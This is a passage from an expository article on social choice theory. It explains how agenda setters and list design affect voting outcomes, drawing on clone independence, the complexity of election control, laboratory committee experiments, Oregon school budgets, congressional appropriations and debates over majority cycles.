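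The voters in the model also act separately. Ben and Cara pass all three of the chair's proposals, though both would rather have kept the heated pool. They could keep it if they could bind themselves to vote no three times. Otherwise, Ben could join Ann in the last round and get the park, his first choice. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs would weaken the setter and what would happen if a committee controlled the agenda. The setter's power also depends on having the sole right to propose. If proposers change, the power may pass to whoever makes the last proposal.

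## Can the list itself be built to produce a chosen winner?

Many groups vote only once, on a whole list of options. There is then no order of votes to set and no earlier results to adapt to, but the setter still controls the list. She can leave an option out, add one, or list nearly the same option twice.

Suppose 100 people rank three plans, L, M and R.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
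|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | L | M | R |
| 33 | R | M | L |
| 16 | M | L | R |
| 16 | M | R | L |

M is the Condorcet winner, since it beats L by 65 to 35 and R by 67 to 33. If the setter leaves M off the list, L beats R by 51 to 49.

The voting rule determines whether a setter who wants L needs to do this. Under plurality, the option with the most first-place votes wins. Instant-runoff voting drops the option with the fewest first-place votes, passes its ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeats until one option has a majority. The Borda count, with three options, gives two points for first place and one for second. A Condorcet rule is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner when the list contains one.

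| List | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Condorcet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, R | L | L | M | M |
| L, R | L | L | L | L |
| L, M | M | M | M | M |
| M, R | M | M | M | M |

Under Borda or a Condorcet rule, a setter who wants L has to strike M. Under plurality or instant runoff, L wins even with all three plans on the list, because M has the fewest first places. A setter who wants M then has to strike either L or R. R loses to both rivals, so it can win only if it is the only plan on the list.

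### Adding a copy

Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer A to B. A setter who wants B adds A2, which differs from A only in some detail. Under plurality voting, A's supporters split, with 28 voting for A and 27 for A2, and B wins with 45.

This trick fails under instant runoff. A2 is eliminated first, its 27 ballots go to A, and A wins by 55 to 45. Adding a copy of A doesn't hurt A under the Borda count either, but adding a copy of B helps B. Suppose the setter adds B2 and every voter ranks it just below B. The 55 voters who prefer A give A two points and B one. The other 45 give B two points and B2 one. B now wins by 145 points to 110, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

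Votes sometimes split this way without anybody planning it. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) describe the 1934 race for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Zimmerman won 95,519 votes and Dunne 86,923, together nearly 60% of the total, but the Democrat Charles Martin won with 116,677. The ballots did not record second choices, so it isn't certain that either Republican would have won alone. The economist Nicolaus Tideman, who first studied the problem formally, recalls winning a school election as a child by nominating his opponent's best friend.

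Berker and colleagues point out that texts, unlike human candidates, are easy to copy. If an organization votes on drafts of its guiding principles, anyone who can submit a draft can submit a near-duplicate of one already on the list.

### Arrow's independence condition

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow stated a formal condition that rules out this weakness. His "independence of irrelevant alternatives" requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how voters rank those two. Plurality violates this condition. Suppose A, A2 and B are on the list and everybody ranks A2 last, so that A has 55 first places and B has 45. If 27 of A's supporters move A2 to the top, A falls to 28 and B finishes ahead of it, although every voter still ranks A and B as before.

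Arrow's theorem says that no reasonable rule passes this test for all possible preferences. In the version given by Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, there are at least three options, and a rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It satisfies independence.
- It ranks one option above another whenever every voter does.
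- It has no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

The theorem does not exclude rules that work on restricted preferences. The rankings of L, M and R are single-peaked, with M in the middle, and majority comparisons on such preferences produce a consistent group ranking (apart from ties). Here the ranking is M, then L, then R. Majority comparison satisfies independence, because L beats R by 51 to 49 whatever voters think of M.

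The setter can still elect L by leaving out M, even under a rule that fully meets Arrow's independence condition. That condition protects the comparison between L and R, which doesn't change when she removes the option ranked above them.

### Rules that resist copies

Tideman proposed a more modest test in 1987. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule is "independent of clones" if adding or removing one clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or whether any given option outside the set wins.

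Plurality and Borda both fail this test. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), the only well-known rule that passed when Tideman checked was the single transferable vote, whose single-winner form is instant runoff. It does not always elect the Condorcet winner, so he devised Ranked Pairs, which does. Ranked Pairs locks in pairwise majorities from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. The winner is the option that no locked-in majority defeats.

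Ranked Pairs originally failed to be independent of clones in some cases with tied margins. Tideman and a colleague fixed this in 1989, but *Split Cycle* (2020) notes that the fix treats voters unequally, because one voter's ranking breaks the ties. Two later rules, Schulze's and Split Cycle, are also independent of clones and elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for small groups, uses Schulze's rule.

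A rule that passes may still choose the less popular of two clones. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters, in which A1 and A2 are two versions of the same proposal.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A1, A2, B, C |
| 2 | A2, A1, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A2, A1 |
| 3 | C, A2, A1, B |

Under instant runoff, A2 has two first places and drops out first. A1 then wins, although nine of the 12 voters prefer A2. If the setter lists only one version, that version wins. She can therefore choose the wording, even though she can't use copies to defeat the proposal. Berker and colleagues study a stricter test, composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose the best set of clones and then the best option within it. Instant runoff, Schulze's rule and Split Cycle fail, while the repaired version of Ranked Pairs passes. They also show how to convert other rules into ones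 that pass.

A larger difficulty is that real options are rarely perfect clones, because in a large electorate somebody will rank a third option between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that with four or more options, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule can all fail to be independent of near-clones, even if the share of such voters is tiny. The following case applies his construction to 101 voters.

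| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 24 | A1, A2, C, D |
| 24 | A2, A1, C, D |
| 24 | D, A1, A2, C |
| 25 | C, D, A1, A2 |
| 2 | A1, D, A2, C |
| 2 | A2, D, A1, C |

All but four voters rank A1 and A2 next to each other. With both on the list, D has the fewest first places, 24, and drops out under instant runoff. Its ballots go to A1, which eventually wins. If the setter removes either version of A, the other starts with 50 first places, D with 26 and C with 25. C drops out instead, its ballots go to D, and D wins 51 to 50. A setter who wants A therefore gains by listing it twice, even though instant runoff is supposed to make copies harmless.

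The three rules do better with three options. Delemazure tests whether at least one of the two near-clones can always be removed without changing the outcome, except for which near-clone wins. Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule always pass if there is a single winner, and instant runoff passes if no more than a third of voters rank the third option between the near-clones.

He also tested the rules on real rankings. None of 1,070 local elections in Scotland contained perfect clones, although parties often ran several candidates. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the result, especially under rules that are independent of clones. Flanigan and Volić report that spoilers were extremely rare under both instant runoff and Condorcet methods in about 3,000 American, Scottish and Australian elections. These figures are reassuring for ordinary elections,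 but they are weaker evidence about a setter who searches for a spoiler, because nobody in those elections could add candidates at will.

Delemazure's third dataset is closer to that situation. It holds rankings from 2,581 groups of five people, with each group judging four statements written by a language model. The statements were often very similar because the model wrote all four from the same set of opinions.

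### How hard is it to find the right list?

A setter who wants to add or remove options has to work out which ones. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, asked how much computation this takes. They gave the chairman every advantage, assuming that he knows all the rankings and that everybody votes sincerely, and sorted voting rules by what he could then achieve:

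- A rule is immune to a kind of control if the chairman can never use it to turn a losing option into the sole winner.
- A rule is vulnerable if he sometimes can, and a fast method always tells him when.
- A rule is resistant if he sometimes can, but recognizing the opportunity is NP-complete.

They compared plurality with what they called Condorcet voting, in which an option wins only if it beats every other option in a one-on-one vote. *Anyone but Him* extended the analysis to a chairman who only wants to keep one option from winning.

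| The chairman's method | Plurality | Condorcet voting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding options to elect a favourite | resistant | immune |
| Removing options to elect a favourite | resistant | vulnerable |
| Adding options to stop a rival | resistant | vulnerable |

Under Condorcet voting, adding options cannot turn a losing option into the winner, because an option that loses to a rival on a short list still loses to it on a longer one. Removing options can work, and the chairman only has to count the rivals that beat his favourite and strike them. L has one such rival, M. The unheated pool has two, the park and the heated pool, which all three councillors prefer to it. If the chairman strikes both, the unheated pool beats the library and wins. He can also stop a rival from winning by adding an option that beats it.

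Condorcet voting's immunity can fail when a group must pick a winner even if majorities form a cycle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara prefer the heated pool to the library by two to one. The chairman then adds the park, which beats the pool but loses to the library. Condorcet voting now has no winner, so the outcome depends on how the group breaks cycles. If its method favours the library, the chairman can get the library elected by adding the park.

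Plurality is harder to control because the effect of one addition depends on the others. Bartholdi and colleagues prove this with an election in which the chairman's favourite is second and a third option is close behind. Each spoiler takes votes from both the leader and the favourite. The chairman has to add enough of the right spoilers to put the leader behind the favourite, but if he adds too many, the third option wins.

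As under the amendment and successive procedures, this difficulty offers little protection when there are few possible options. With ten potential spoilers there are 1,024 combinations, and a computer can check them all almost instantly, though Bartholdi and colleagues thought even a small election might be too much for a chairman with pencil and paper. The problem can be hard even with few voters. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) cites a proof that finding which options to add is NP-complete with only eight voters under Llull's rule, a Condorcet rule based on pairwise contests.

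### Sponsors who enter or withdraw

People other than the setter can also shape the list. A candidate decides whether to run, and the sponsor of a motion decides whether to move it. In *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) call a voting procedure "candidate stable" if a losing candidate can never change the winner by withdrawing. They proved that with three or more candidates, a candidate-stable procedure that always elects a candidate whom every voter ranks first must be a dictatorship.

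A draft that Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) circulated under the same title gives an example that matches the councillors' rankings of the library, the park and the heated pool. Under the amendment procedure with the order library, park, pool, councillors who look ahead choose the park, as before. If the pool's sponsor withdraws, the library beats the park. A sponsor who prefers the library to the park and knows the pool can't win will therefore withdraw.

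The result changes if candidates vote too. The draft describes a procedure with three candidates and one outsider. If only two candidates stand, the outsider picks the winner. If all three stand, the outsider sets the order of pairwise votes and only the candidates vote. Nobody is a dictator under this procedure, and no candidate can gain by withdrawing as long as each likes winning best.

Sophisticated voters, who look ahead to later votes, never choose a Pareto-dominated option from a fixed list under the amendment procedure. Dutta and colleagues show that such voters may choose one if sponsors decide what goes on the list. Their example, which they credit to Jeffrey Banks, uses the same rankings that the councillors gave the four projects.

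Suppose the order is park, unheated pool, library, heated pool, and the heated pool's sponsor has to decide whether to enter it:

1. If he stays out, the unheated pool wins. It would beat the library in the final vote, whereas the park would lose to it, so Ben and Cara vote for the unheated pool over the park in the first round.
2. If he enters, the park wins. It is the only other project that beats the heated pool, which now comes last.
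3. If he would rather see an unheated pool than a park, perhaps because he hopes to build it, he stays out.

The library's sponsor must also prefer the unheated pool to the park, since the park would win if the library withdrew. The park's sponsor can't change the outcome by withdrawing. The council then gets an unheated pool although all three councillors prefer a heated one. No councillor has voted badly, because choosing the unheated pool was their best response to the list.

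### What no voting rule can repair

An option that nobody lists cannot win under the definition of a voting procedure that Dutta and colleagues use. The procedure chooses only from the listed options and ignores how voters rank any others.

Suppose two towns hold the vote between L and R. In one, M would beat both, and in the other, all 100 voters would rank M last. If neither list includes M, the ballots in the two towns are identical, with 51 for L and 49 for R, so any rule that uses only the ballots must give both towns the same result. A better way of counting can stop a copy from splitting the vote, but it can't account for preferences about options that were left off the list.

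The voters may not notice a missing option either. In the first town, 65 people would rather have M than the plan that won, but they can object only if they have thought of M. That is easy when the choice is between a low, a middle and a high budget, but much harder when the options are long texts or packages that somebody had to work out.

A list can also look complete when it isn't. Suppose the library's budget is again the only issue, with Ann's ideal at 30, Ben's at 40 and Cara's at 50. Every budget from 30 to 50 is efficient, meaning that it is on the Pareto frontier. Consider these two lists:

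- 30, 34, 36, 45, 50
- 30, 35, 44, 46, 50

Both lists have five budgets and cover the whole efficient range. Under a Condorcet rule, the winner is the budget closest to Ben's ideal of 40, which is 36 on the first list and 44 on the second. The setter chooses between these two winners by deciding where to leave the gap around 40, and her power depends on the size of that gap. If neighbouring budgets are never more than 4 apart, the winner can't be more than 2 away from Ben's ideal. If the list has to include every voter's favourite, 40 is on it and wins.

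With two issues, including everybody's favourite is no longer enough. In the earlier example of councillors choosing library and road spending, Ann's ideal point is (0, 0), Ben's is (10, 0) and Cara's is (5, 8.66), in units of 100,000. Every package inside the triangle formed by these points, or on its edge, is efficient. The setter offers six packages, the three favourites and three compromises.

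| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites | (0, 0), (10, 0), (5, 8.66) | (0, 0), (10, 0), (5, 8.66) |
| Compromises | (3, 0), (8, 0), (3, 4) | (7, 0), (2, 0), (7, 4) |
| Winner | (3, 0) | (7, 0) |

On the first list, (3, 0) beats every other package by two votes to one:

| Rival | Votes for (3, 0) |
|---|---|
| Ann's favourite, (0, 0) | Ben, Cara |
| Ben's favourite, (10, 0) | Ann, Cara |
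| Cara's favourite, (5, 8.66) | Ann, Ben |
| (8, 0) | Ann, Cara |
| (3, 4) | Ann, Ben |

The second list mirrors the first, so (7, 0) wins in the same way. The library gets an extra 300,000 with one list and 700,000 with the other. Any Condorcet rule gives these results, and so do pairwise votes in any order, whether or not the councillors look ahead. Neither list includes the package at the centre of the triangle, (5, 2.89), which would beat either winner by two votes to one.

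## How much agenda power shows up in experiments and real votes?

The models so far assume that voters have definite preferences, and most assume that the setter knows them. Experimenters can come close to these conditions by paying each member of a small committee on a different pay scale, according to what the committee decides, so they know who wants what. In legislatures and town referendums the stakes are real, but researchers have to infer preferences from votes, budgets and speeches.

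### Splitting a long list

The flying club could not compare every pair of possible aircraft fleets, since 300 fleets would make 44,850 pairs. Two members, the economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine, used a series of questions instead. Each question divides the remaining options into two groups, and the majority keeps one of them. The agenda is then a tree that branches at every vote until one option is left. A club planning a banquet, for example, could settle the food before the dress code or the other way round, and few members would suspect a motive behind the order.

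The choice of questions matters because members vote on groups of options, and there is more than one sensible way to do that. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, a member may vote for the group that contains her favourite, the one that leaves out her least favourite, or the one she likes better on average.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara again choose between the library, the park and the two pools, with the same rankings. The table shows where three opening questions lead if all three councillors vote in the same way.

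| First question | Vote for the favourite | Avoid the worst | Vote for the better average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library or park, against either pool | library | heated pool | library or heated pool |
| Library or heated pool, against park or unheated pool | heated pool | heated pool | heated pool |
| Library or unheated pool, against park or heated pool | park | park | park or unheated pool |

The result in the top row depends on how Ben votes. His favourite, the park, is in the same group as his last choice, the library. If he votes for his favourite, he and Ann rule out the pools, and the library then beats the park. If he votes to avoid the library, he and Cara keep the pools. A chair who wants the library therefore has to guess how Ben will vote, while a chair who wants the heated pool can ask the question in the middle row without having to guess.

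Plott and Levine reported that their agenda led the club to the kind of fleet they wanted. A single meeting can't show that the agenda caused this, because nobody knows what the club would have bought under a different agenda. So they ran laboratory experiments that gave groups the same preferences but different agendas. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) wrote in *Communication and Agenda Influence* that these experiments leave "little doubt" that the agenda can be a major influence on a group's final choice.

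The early experiments, however, severely restricted conversation among members. Several theories and some related experiments suggested that the agenda would matter less if members could talk, presumably because they could then learn what others wanted and agree on a plan. Cohen and colleagues therefore created the "chocolate pizza" design to encourage discussion. The agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome. Two of the three researchers had also run the original experiments, so this was not an independent check, but it does make it harder to attribute the earlier result to the limits on conversation.

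### Committees that anyone can amend

Other experiments removed the agenda setter to see what a committee chooses when every member can propose amendments. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) gave members fixed preferences and compared the results with the predictions of models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The best predictor was the core, the set of outcomes that no group has both the power and the desire to replace. Under majority rule, with an odd number of voters who each judge a policy by its distance from their ideal point, the core contains only the Condorcet winner, or is empty if there isn't one.

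Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, later used one of the same sets of preferences. Five members had to agree on a point in a plane, and their ideal points were (30, 52), (39, 68), (62, 109), (165, 32) and (25, 72). The second member's ideal point is the Condorcet winner because the other four form two pairs lying in opposite directions from it, as Plott's symmetry condition requires. Discussion started from a motion at (200, 150). If the committee agreed on nothing, it got (−200, −200), which was far worse for everyone than any likely agreement.

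Fiorina and Plott's committees ended up an average of 4.8 units from the Condorcet winner when members could earn a lot of money, and more than 20 units away when they could earn little. The Condorcet winner was one member's ideal point, and the nearest ideal point of any other member was about 15 units away, so only the high-pay committees ended up close to the Condorcet winner on average. Fiorina and Plott concluded that many experiments in social psychology, where participants had little reason to care about the result, might have little relevance to politics.

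Kormendi and Plott rewarded their participants, MBA students at the University of Chicago, with course credit instead. Each student was ranked against those who held the same seat on other committees, so members of a committee did not compete with one another. The top fifth in each seat got two points towards their final grade, and the next fifth got one. The seven committees that used ordinary majority rule finished an average of 2.2 units from the Condorcet winner, and two of them reached it exactly.

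Fiorina and Plott also ran committees whose preferences had no Condorcet winner. The outcomes varied less than some of the theory had suggested. That counts against reading McKelvey's theorem to mean that majority rule by itself will lead just anywhere, but it doesn't test what the theorem implies about an agenda setter's power, because these committees had no setter.

Sauermann (2016), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, repeated two of Fiorina and Plott's designs but had each committee make several decisions over time with the same preferences. The outcomes moved away from the core as the experiment went on, so a Condorcet winner attracts committees less reliably than the earlier results implied. Committees without a Condorcet winner did not behave noticeably differently from those with one. If cycles made majority decisions unstable, the two kinds of committee should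 have differed.

People may also stick with an outcome because they care about fairness. Sauermann and Kaiser (2010) describe a model by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which an unjust result makes people feel a loss, even if they gain money from it. Suppose three members share nine units equally, and each would feel an unjust split as a loss of 2. Two of them could take 4.5 each and leave the third with nothing, but each would gain only 1.5, so they leave the equal split alone. No other split can give two members more than 3 extra units between them, which is less than their combined loss of 4, so at least one of them would refuse. The equal split is therefore stable. If one member doesn't mind injustice, he can offer another 5.5 units and keep 3.5, and both are better off. A strong enough shared dislike of injustice can thus produce a stable result even when a group divides money,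 where majority choices would otherwise cycle.

### One member who controls amendments

Kormendi and Plott's other committees had an agenda setter, the "convener", who alone could propose anything other than the default. The other members could discuss whatever they liked, and a proposal still needed a majority. Isaac and Plott had tested the same rule in 1978 with committees of three choosing among ten options, but the predicted outcome also looked fair, so it was hard to tell whether power or fairness explained the result. Kormendi and Plott's design put the Condorcet winner far from the convener's ideal.

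| Convener | Committees | Average distance of outcome from the Condorcet winner | Distance of convener's ideal from the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2.2 | – |
| Third member | 5 | 10 | 47 |
| Fourth member | 8 | 50 | 131 |

Preferences were identical in all three conditions, so the convener's power explains the difference. When the fourth member was convener, one committee still chose exactly (39, 68), while another went as far as (120, 52), nearly two-thirds of the way to his ideal.

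With a convener, the core is the line from the Condorcet winner to the convener's ideal. Outcomes were on average between 5 and 6 units from that line, which Kormendi and Plott counted as a success for the theory. But the line is 131 units long, so the theory doesn't specify how much a convener gains. Romer and Rosenthal's setter model is more precise. Every member would much rather have any of the five ideal points than the default at (−200, −200), so the model predicts that a convener who makes one final offer will get exactly what he wants, but no convener did.

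Several features of the experiment probably weakened the convener. He could make another proposal if the first failed, so the others had some reason to hold out. They could also talk, unlike the voters in Evdokimov's model, and a majority could agree to refuse him together. The grading scheme may have mattered too, because students who ranked in the bottom three-fifths of those playing the same seat got nothing. A member who expected to finish there lost nothing by threatening to vote for the default.

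### Putting your own proposal first

The convener decided what the committee could vote on. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) studies a chair with much less power, who only decides the order of the proposals. The committees had three members and voted on three proposals, each of which could pass or fail on its own. A proposal gave six points to one member and took two points from each of the other two.

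If members care only about their own points and look ahead, the order doesn't matter. The last proposal fails because two members would lose from it. The members know this, so none of them can expect a reward for supporting the second proposal. It fails too, and so does the first. All three end up with nothing, although each would have gained two points if all the proposals had passed.

This game also contains a majority cycle:

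1. All three members prefer passing everything to passing nothing.
2. The first two members would rather drop the third member's proposal, which raises their gain from two points to four.
3. The first and third members would then rather drop the second member's proposal as well.
4. With only the first member's proposal left, the other two prefer to pass nothing.

Fischbacher and Schudy ran an experiment in which either a chair chose the order of votes on proposals or a computer set it at random, and ballots were either secret or open. The data came from 225 participants, who played 12 rounds with changing partners, so nobody could build up a reputation. Members often voted for an early proposal that reduced their own points, hoping that its beneficiary would support theirs later, and the beneficiary often did. Early proposals therefore had an advantage, and most chairs used their control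 over the order selfishly.

Chairs gained from setting the order, particularly when everyone could see how the others voted. Members hurt by the chosen order supported the chair's proposal less often, mostly when the ballot was secret, but the drop was too small to deter chairs. Members who benefited supported it more often. Chairs returned favours more often than other members did, and more proposals passed when a chair set the order than when the computer did. Each proposal that passed added two points to the group's total, so the chair's control made the group as a whole better off.

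This form of agenda power relies on trust, so a theory that assumes all voters are selfish and far-sighted would not predict it. That trust may be stronger in a real committee whose members meet every month than among strangers in a laboratory.

### Steering a group through its subcommittees

An organizer can also shape a decision before the full group votes. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob (2017) put an administrator in charge of a group of ten people, with a list of 15 options and partial knowledge of what the members wanted. The administrator could not change the list, pay anyone or cast a deciding vote. He set up two subcommittees and decided who sat on each, who chaired it, which options it considered and which option would count as its choice if it failed to agree. The whole group then voted between the two subcommittees' choices.

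For example, a council of nine might have three members who share Ann's ranking, three who share Ben's and three who share Cara's. The administrator wants the library, but six of the nine members prefer either pool to it.

| | Members | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subcommittee | 3 with Ann's ranking, 2 with Cara's | library, heated pool | library, 3–2 |
| Second subcommittee | 3 with Ben's ranking, 1 with Cara's | park, unheated pool | park, 3–1 |
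| Full council | all 9 | library, park | library, 6–3 |

Every member takes part in two majority votes, and both pools are eliminated before the full council meets. The administrator puts the heated pool in a subcommittee where the members who would choose it are outnumbered. He then makes sure the other subcommittee sends the full council an option that the library can beat.

In the experiments, groups tended to choose the option the administrator was aiming for. Plott and Merlob also report that participants thought the process was fair, which is perhaps more worrying, since they did not know that the administrator had a goal or why he had divided them as he had. Plott and Merlob accept that an informed group might strongly reject such a design, and they suggest that keeping members uninformed may be essential for it to work. They did not study how a group could protect itself.

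The design also depends on the subcommittees staying apart. If the members with Cara's ranking had talked to those with Ben's, they could have agreed to have the second subcommittee send up the unheated pool, which would have beaten the library 6–3. Those with Ben's ranking would have had to give up their first choice in the subcommittee to avoid ending up with their last choice.

### School budgets in Oregon

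Romer and Rosenthal ran their planned test on school budgets. In the 1970s, an Oregon school district could raise a certain amount of property tax, its tax base, without asking voters. A larger levy needed a majority in a referendum, and if voters kept saying no, the district had to manage on the tax base. In some districts the tax base was too small to open the schools, and some Oregon schools closed for a time.

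This is close to the setter model, with the school board as the proposer and the tax base as the default. Romer and Rosenthal reported in 1982 that the default affected spending in the way the model predicts.

They also argued, with Radu Filimon, that school boards gained from knowing more than the voters. Voters could have responded to state aid for their districts by paying less local tax. The spending data suggested that they largely failed to take the aid into account, so boards could spend it on top of what voters approved.

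Oregon's districts did not get their tax bases at random, so those with low bases might differ in other ways from those with high bases. Statistical controls can adjust only for measured differences.

### Congress makes the offer, the president can refuse it

In the US federal budget process, Congress writes the spending bills, and the president can only sign or veto them. Kiewiet and McCubbins (1988), in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, treat Congress as the setter and the president as a voter who must choose between the bill and the default. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can override a veto.

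The legal default is zero, since an agency without an annual appropriation has no money to spend. In practice, Congress passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution when a bill is late. For over a century, the House Appropriations Committee used much the same formula to draft these resolutions, which Kiewiet and McCubbins call the Fenno Rule, after the political scientist Richard Fenno. Under this formula, agencies may keep spending at last year's rate or at the rate in a bill that the House or both chambers have already passed, whichever is lower.

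Suppose the default budget for an agency is 100 and the median member of Congress wants 120. A veto survives if more than a third of members support it, so an override depends on the member a third of the way up a list ordered from the lowest preferred budget to the highest. Suppose that member wants 106, and so prefers anything up to 112 to the default.

| President's ideal | Largest budget he would sign | Final budget |
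|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 112 |
| 104 | 108 | 112 |
| 108 | 116 | 116 |
| 115 | 130 | 120 |
| 140 | 180 | 120 |

A president who wants 108 can get the budget down from 120 to 116, because Congress knows that he would veto anything larger and that the veto would stand. A president who wants 104 or less can get it down to 112, but no further, because Congress would override him. A president who wants 140 gets 120 and can't raise it, because Congress knows that a veto would return the agency to 100, which he likes even less.

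The veto should help a president who wants to spend less than Congress, but not one who wants to spend more, because the default is low. A high default would reverse this. Farm price supports, for example, would revert to levels in a 1938 law that were far above those in force, so there the veto helps a president who wants more.

Kiewiet and McCubbins tested the prediction with 1,230 observations of 43 federal agencies from fiscal year 1948 to 1979. They compared the president's request for each agency with the amount Congress finally appropriated, measuring both relative to the previous year's appropriation. If Congress appropriated at least as much as the president requested, they classed him as wanting less than Congress and therefore having some leverage. If Congress appropriated less, they classed him as wanting more and having none.

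| Estimated effect on an agency's final appropriation | President has leverage | President has none |
|---|---|---|
| A presidential request 10% higher | about 10% more | about 4.6% more |
| Democrats' share of House Appropriations Committee seats 10 points higher | almost nothing | about 2% more |
| Election year | no clear effect | about 3% more |
| Higher unemployment | no clear effect | more money |

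The president's request mattered about twice as much when he had leverage. Party strength, elections and unemployment, which shape what Congress wants, made a clear difference only when he had none. The pattern of vetoes fits too. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills between 1948 and 1979, and none because it spent too little. (Jimmy Carter's 1978 veto of a public works bill looks like an exception, since the bill called for less money than he had requested, but he objected that its new projects would cost more in the long run.)

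The strict form of the model still fails, because it predicts that a president without leverage has no influence, and the estimate of 4.6% is well above zero. Kiewiet and McCubbins point out that presidents have other resources, such as public opinion and favours, but argue that the imbalance should remain despite these. A bill also covers many agencies, which allows trades that a one-agency model leaves out.

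Another weakness is that nobody observed what Congress or the president really wanted. The classification depends on the outcome of the process it is meant to explain, and it works only if the president's requests are honest. A president who wants less than Congress might ask for less still, to make his veto threat more convincing. Kiewiet and McCubbins reply that Congress would learn to correct for such exaggeration and that voters would dislike it. They also used statistical methods that let requests and final amounts influence each other. But the variable they used in place of the actual request correlated with it at only about 0.4, which they call "only adequate".

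Kiewiet and McCubbins describe the Fenno Rule as an insurance policy against extortion by the Appropriations Committee. The committee writes the bills, but a default of zero would give it less power over the rest of Congress than it might seem, because its threat to let an agency close is hardly ever credible. Most committee members want the agency to stay open, and if enough of them were willing to carry out the threat, the rest of Congress would not put up with it for long. A committee staff member gave Kiewiet and McCubbins a more practical reason for the rule. If a stopgap law let an agency spend more than the final bill allowed, the agency might hire people it would then have to dismiss.

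Romer and Rosenthal warned in 1978 that reviewing programmes from a base of zero would help the agencies that ask for money. Congress could have used zero as the default every year, but it has routinely replaced it with something close to last year's budget.

### Did majorities really go round in circles?

William Riker drew a much more dramatic conclusion from the theory of voting. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that policy is likely to swing widely where majorities have no stable choice, and that we can therefore learn little about what the people want from election and committee results. He supported the argument with historical cases, the most famous being the Powell amendment.

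In 1956 the House of Representatives added an amendment on segregated schools to a school aid bill, then defeated the amended bill. Members chose first between the amended bill and the original, and then between the amended bill and no bill. They never voted between the original bill and no bill, so the case for a cycle depends on how that vote would have gone and on whether members voted sincerely on the amendment.

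| Did a majority truly prefer the amended bill to the plain one? | Did a majority prefer the plain bill to no bill? | What the 1956 votes then show |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a majority cycle |
| No | Yes | opponents used the amendment to kill a bill that was the Condorcet winner |
| Yes or no | No | no bill was the Condorcet winner, and the amendment made no difference |

The table assumes that a majority actually preferred no bill to the amended one. Only the top row supports Riker's claim about cycles. The middle row still involves manipulation, since opponents would have defeated a bill that could have passed without the amendment, but members could have prevented this by voting strategically. Researchers can't distinguish the three cases using only the recorded votes.

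Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's examples of voting cycles in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the evidence for almost all of them fails. Historians usually have to guess at the voters' preferences, and a small change in the guess makes the cycle disappear. His criticism of the individual cases is convincing, but it can't show that cycles never happened, because gaps in the record also make it hard to rule a cycle out.

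In 1981, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why parliaments don't constantly reverse their laws if cycles are as common as the theory suggests. His answer was vote trading, which lets members put together packages that a stable majority supports. Shepsle and Weingast pointed to rules that limit which proposals can come to a vote, such as those giving each committee control over its own subject.

Another explanation is that voters look ahead, which restricts outcomes to the uncovered set, usually a small area near the centre of opinion. Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, calls this the dominant explanation among those based on voters' preferences, and agrees that large, arbitrary shifts in policy are rare. But he notes that it requires voters to consider the ultimate consequences of each vote, and the committees he studied in 2016 seemed not to care whether a Condorcet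 winner existed.

A policy can also remain unchanged because someone controls the agenda. A gatekeeper who likes the default can keep it in place for years, and so can a proposer who has already got what she wants.

### How often ranked ballots contain a cycle

When voters rank the candidates, their ballots record the preferences that historians otherwise have to guess, so researchers can directly count the contests that lack a Condorcet winner. If all rankings were equally likely, between 5.6% and 8.8% of contests with three options would lack one, depending on the number of voters. All 108 short lists in Bredereck and colleagues' data had a Condorcet winner. If the true rate of contests without one were 5.6%, the chance of finding none among 108 independent contests would be about 0.2%, so real rankings have more structure than random ones. The data are compatible with a true rate from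 zero to about 2.7%.

Spoilers were rare under Condorcet methods in Flanigan and Volić's roughly 3,000 elections, which also suggests that cycles are rare. If an election has a Condorcet winner, removing a losing candidate can't change the result, so a spoiler can only appear when there is no Condorcet winner. When the top three candidates form a cycle, the one the winner beats is always a spoiler, because without that candidate the third would win. Counting spoilers under these methods is therefore almost the same as counting cycles.

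A few cycles have turned up in real votes. In the 2021 election for a Minneapolis city council seat, the three leading candidates formed a cycle, in which each would have lost a two-way race to one of the others.

These elections have a handful of candidates, and many voters probably see them in roughly the same order from left to right, the condition under which cycles disappear. A legislature that decides taxes, roads and schools together, or divides money among its members' districts, has far more options, and its members have less reason to place them in a single order. Nobody collects full rankings of thousands of possible budgets. The low count of cycles in elections is therefore weak evidence about the setting in which McKelvey's theorem applies, though laboratory committees that did face such a setting were less chaotic than the theorem might suggest.

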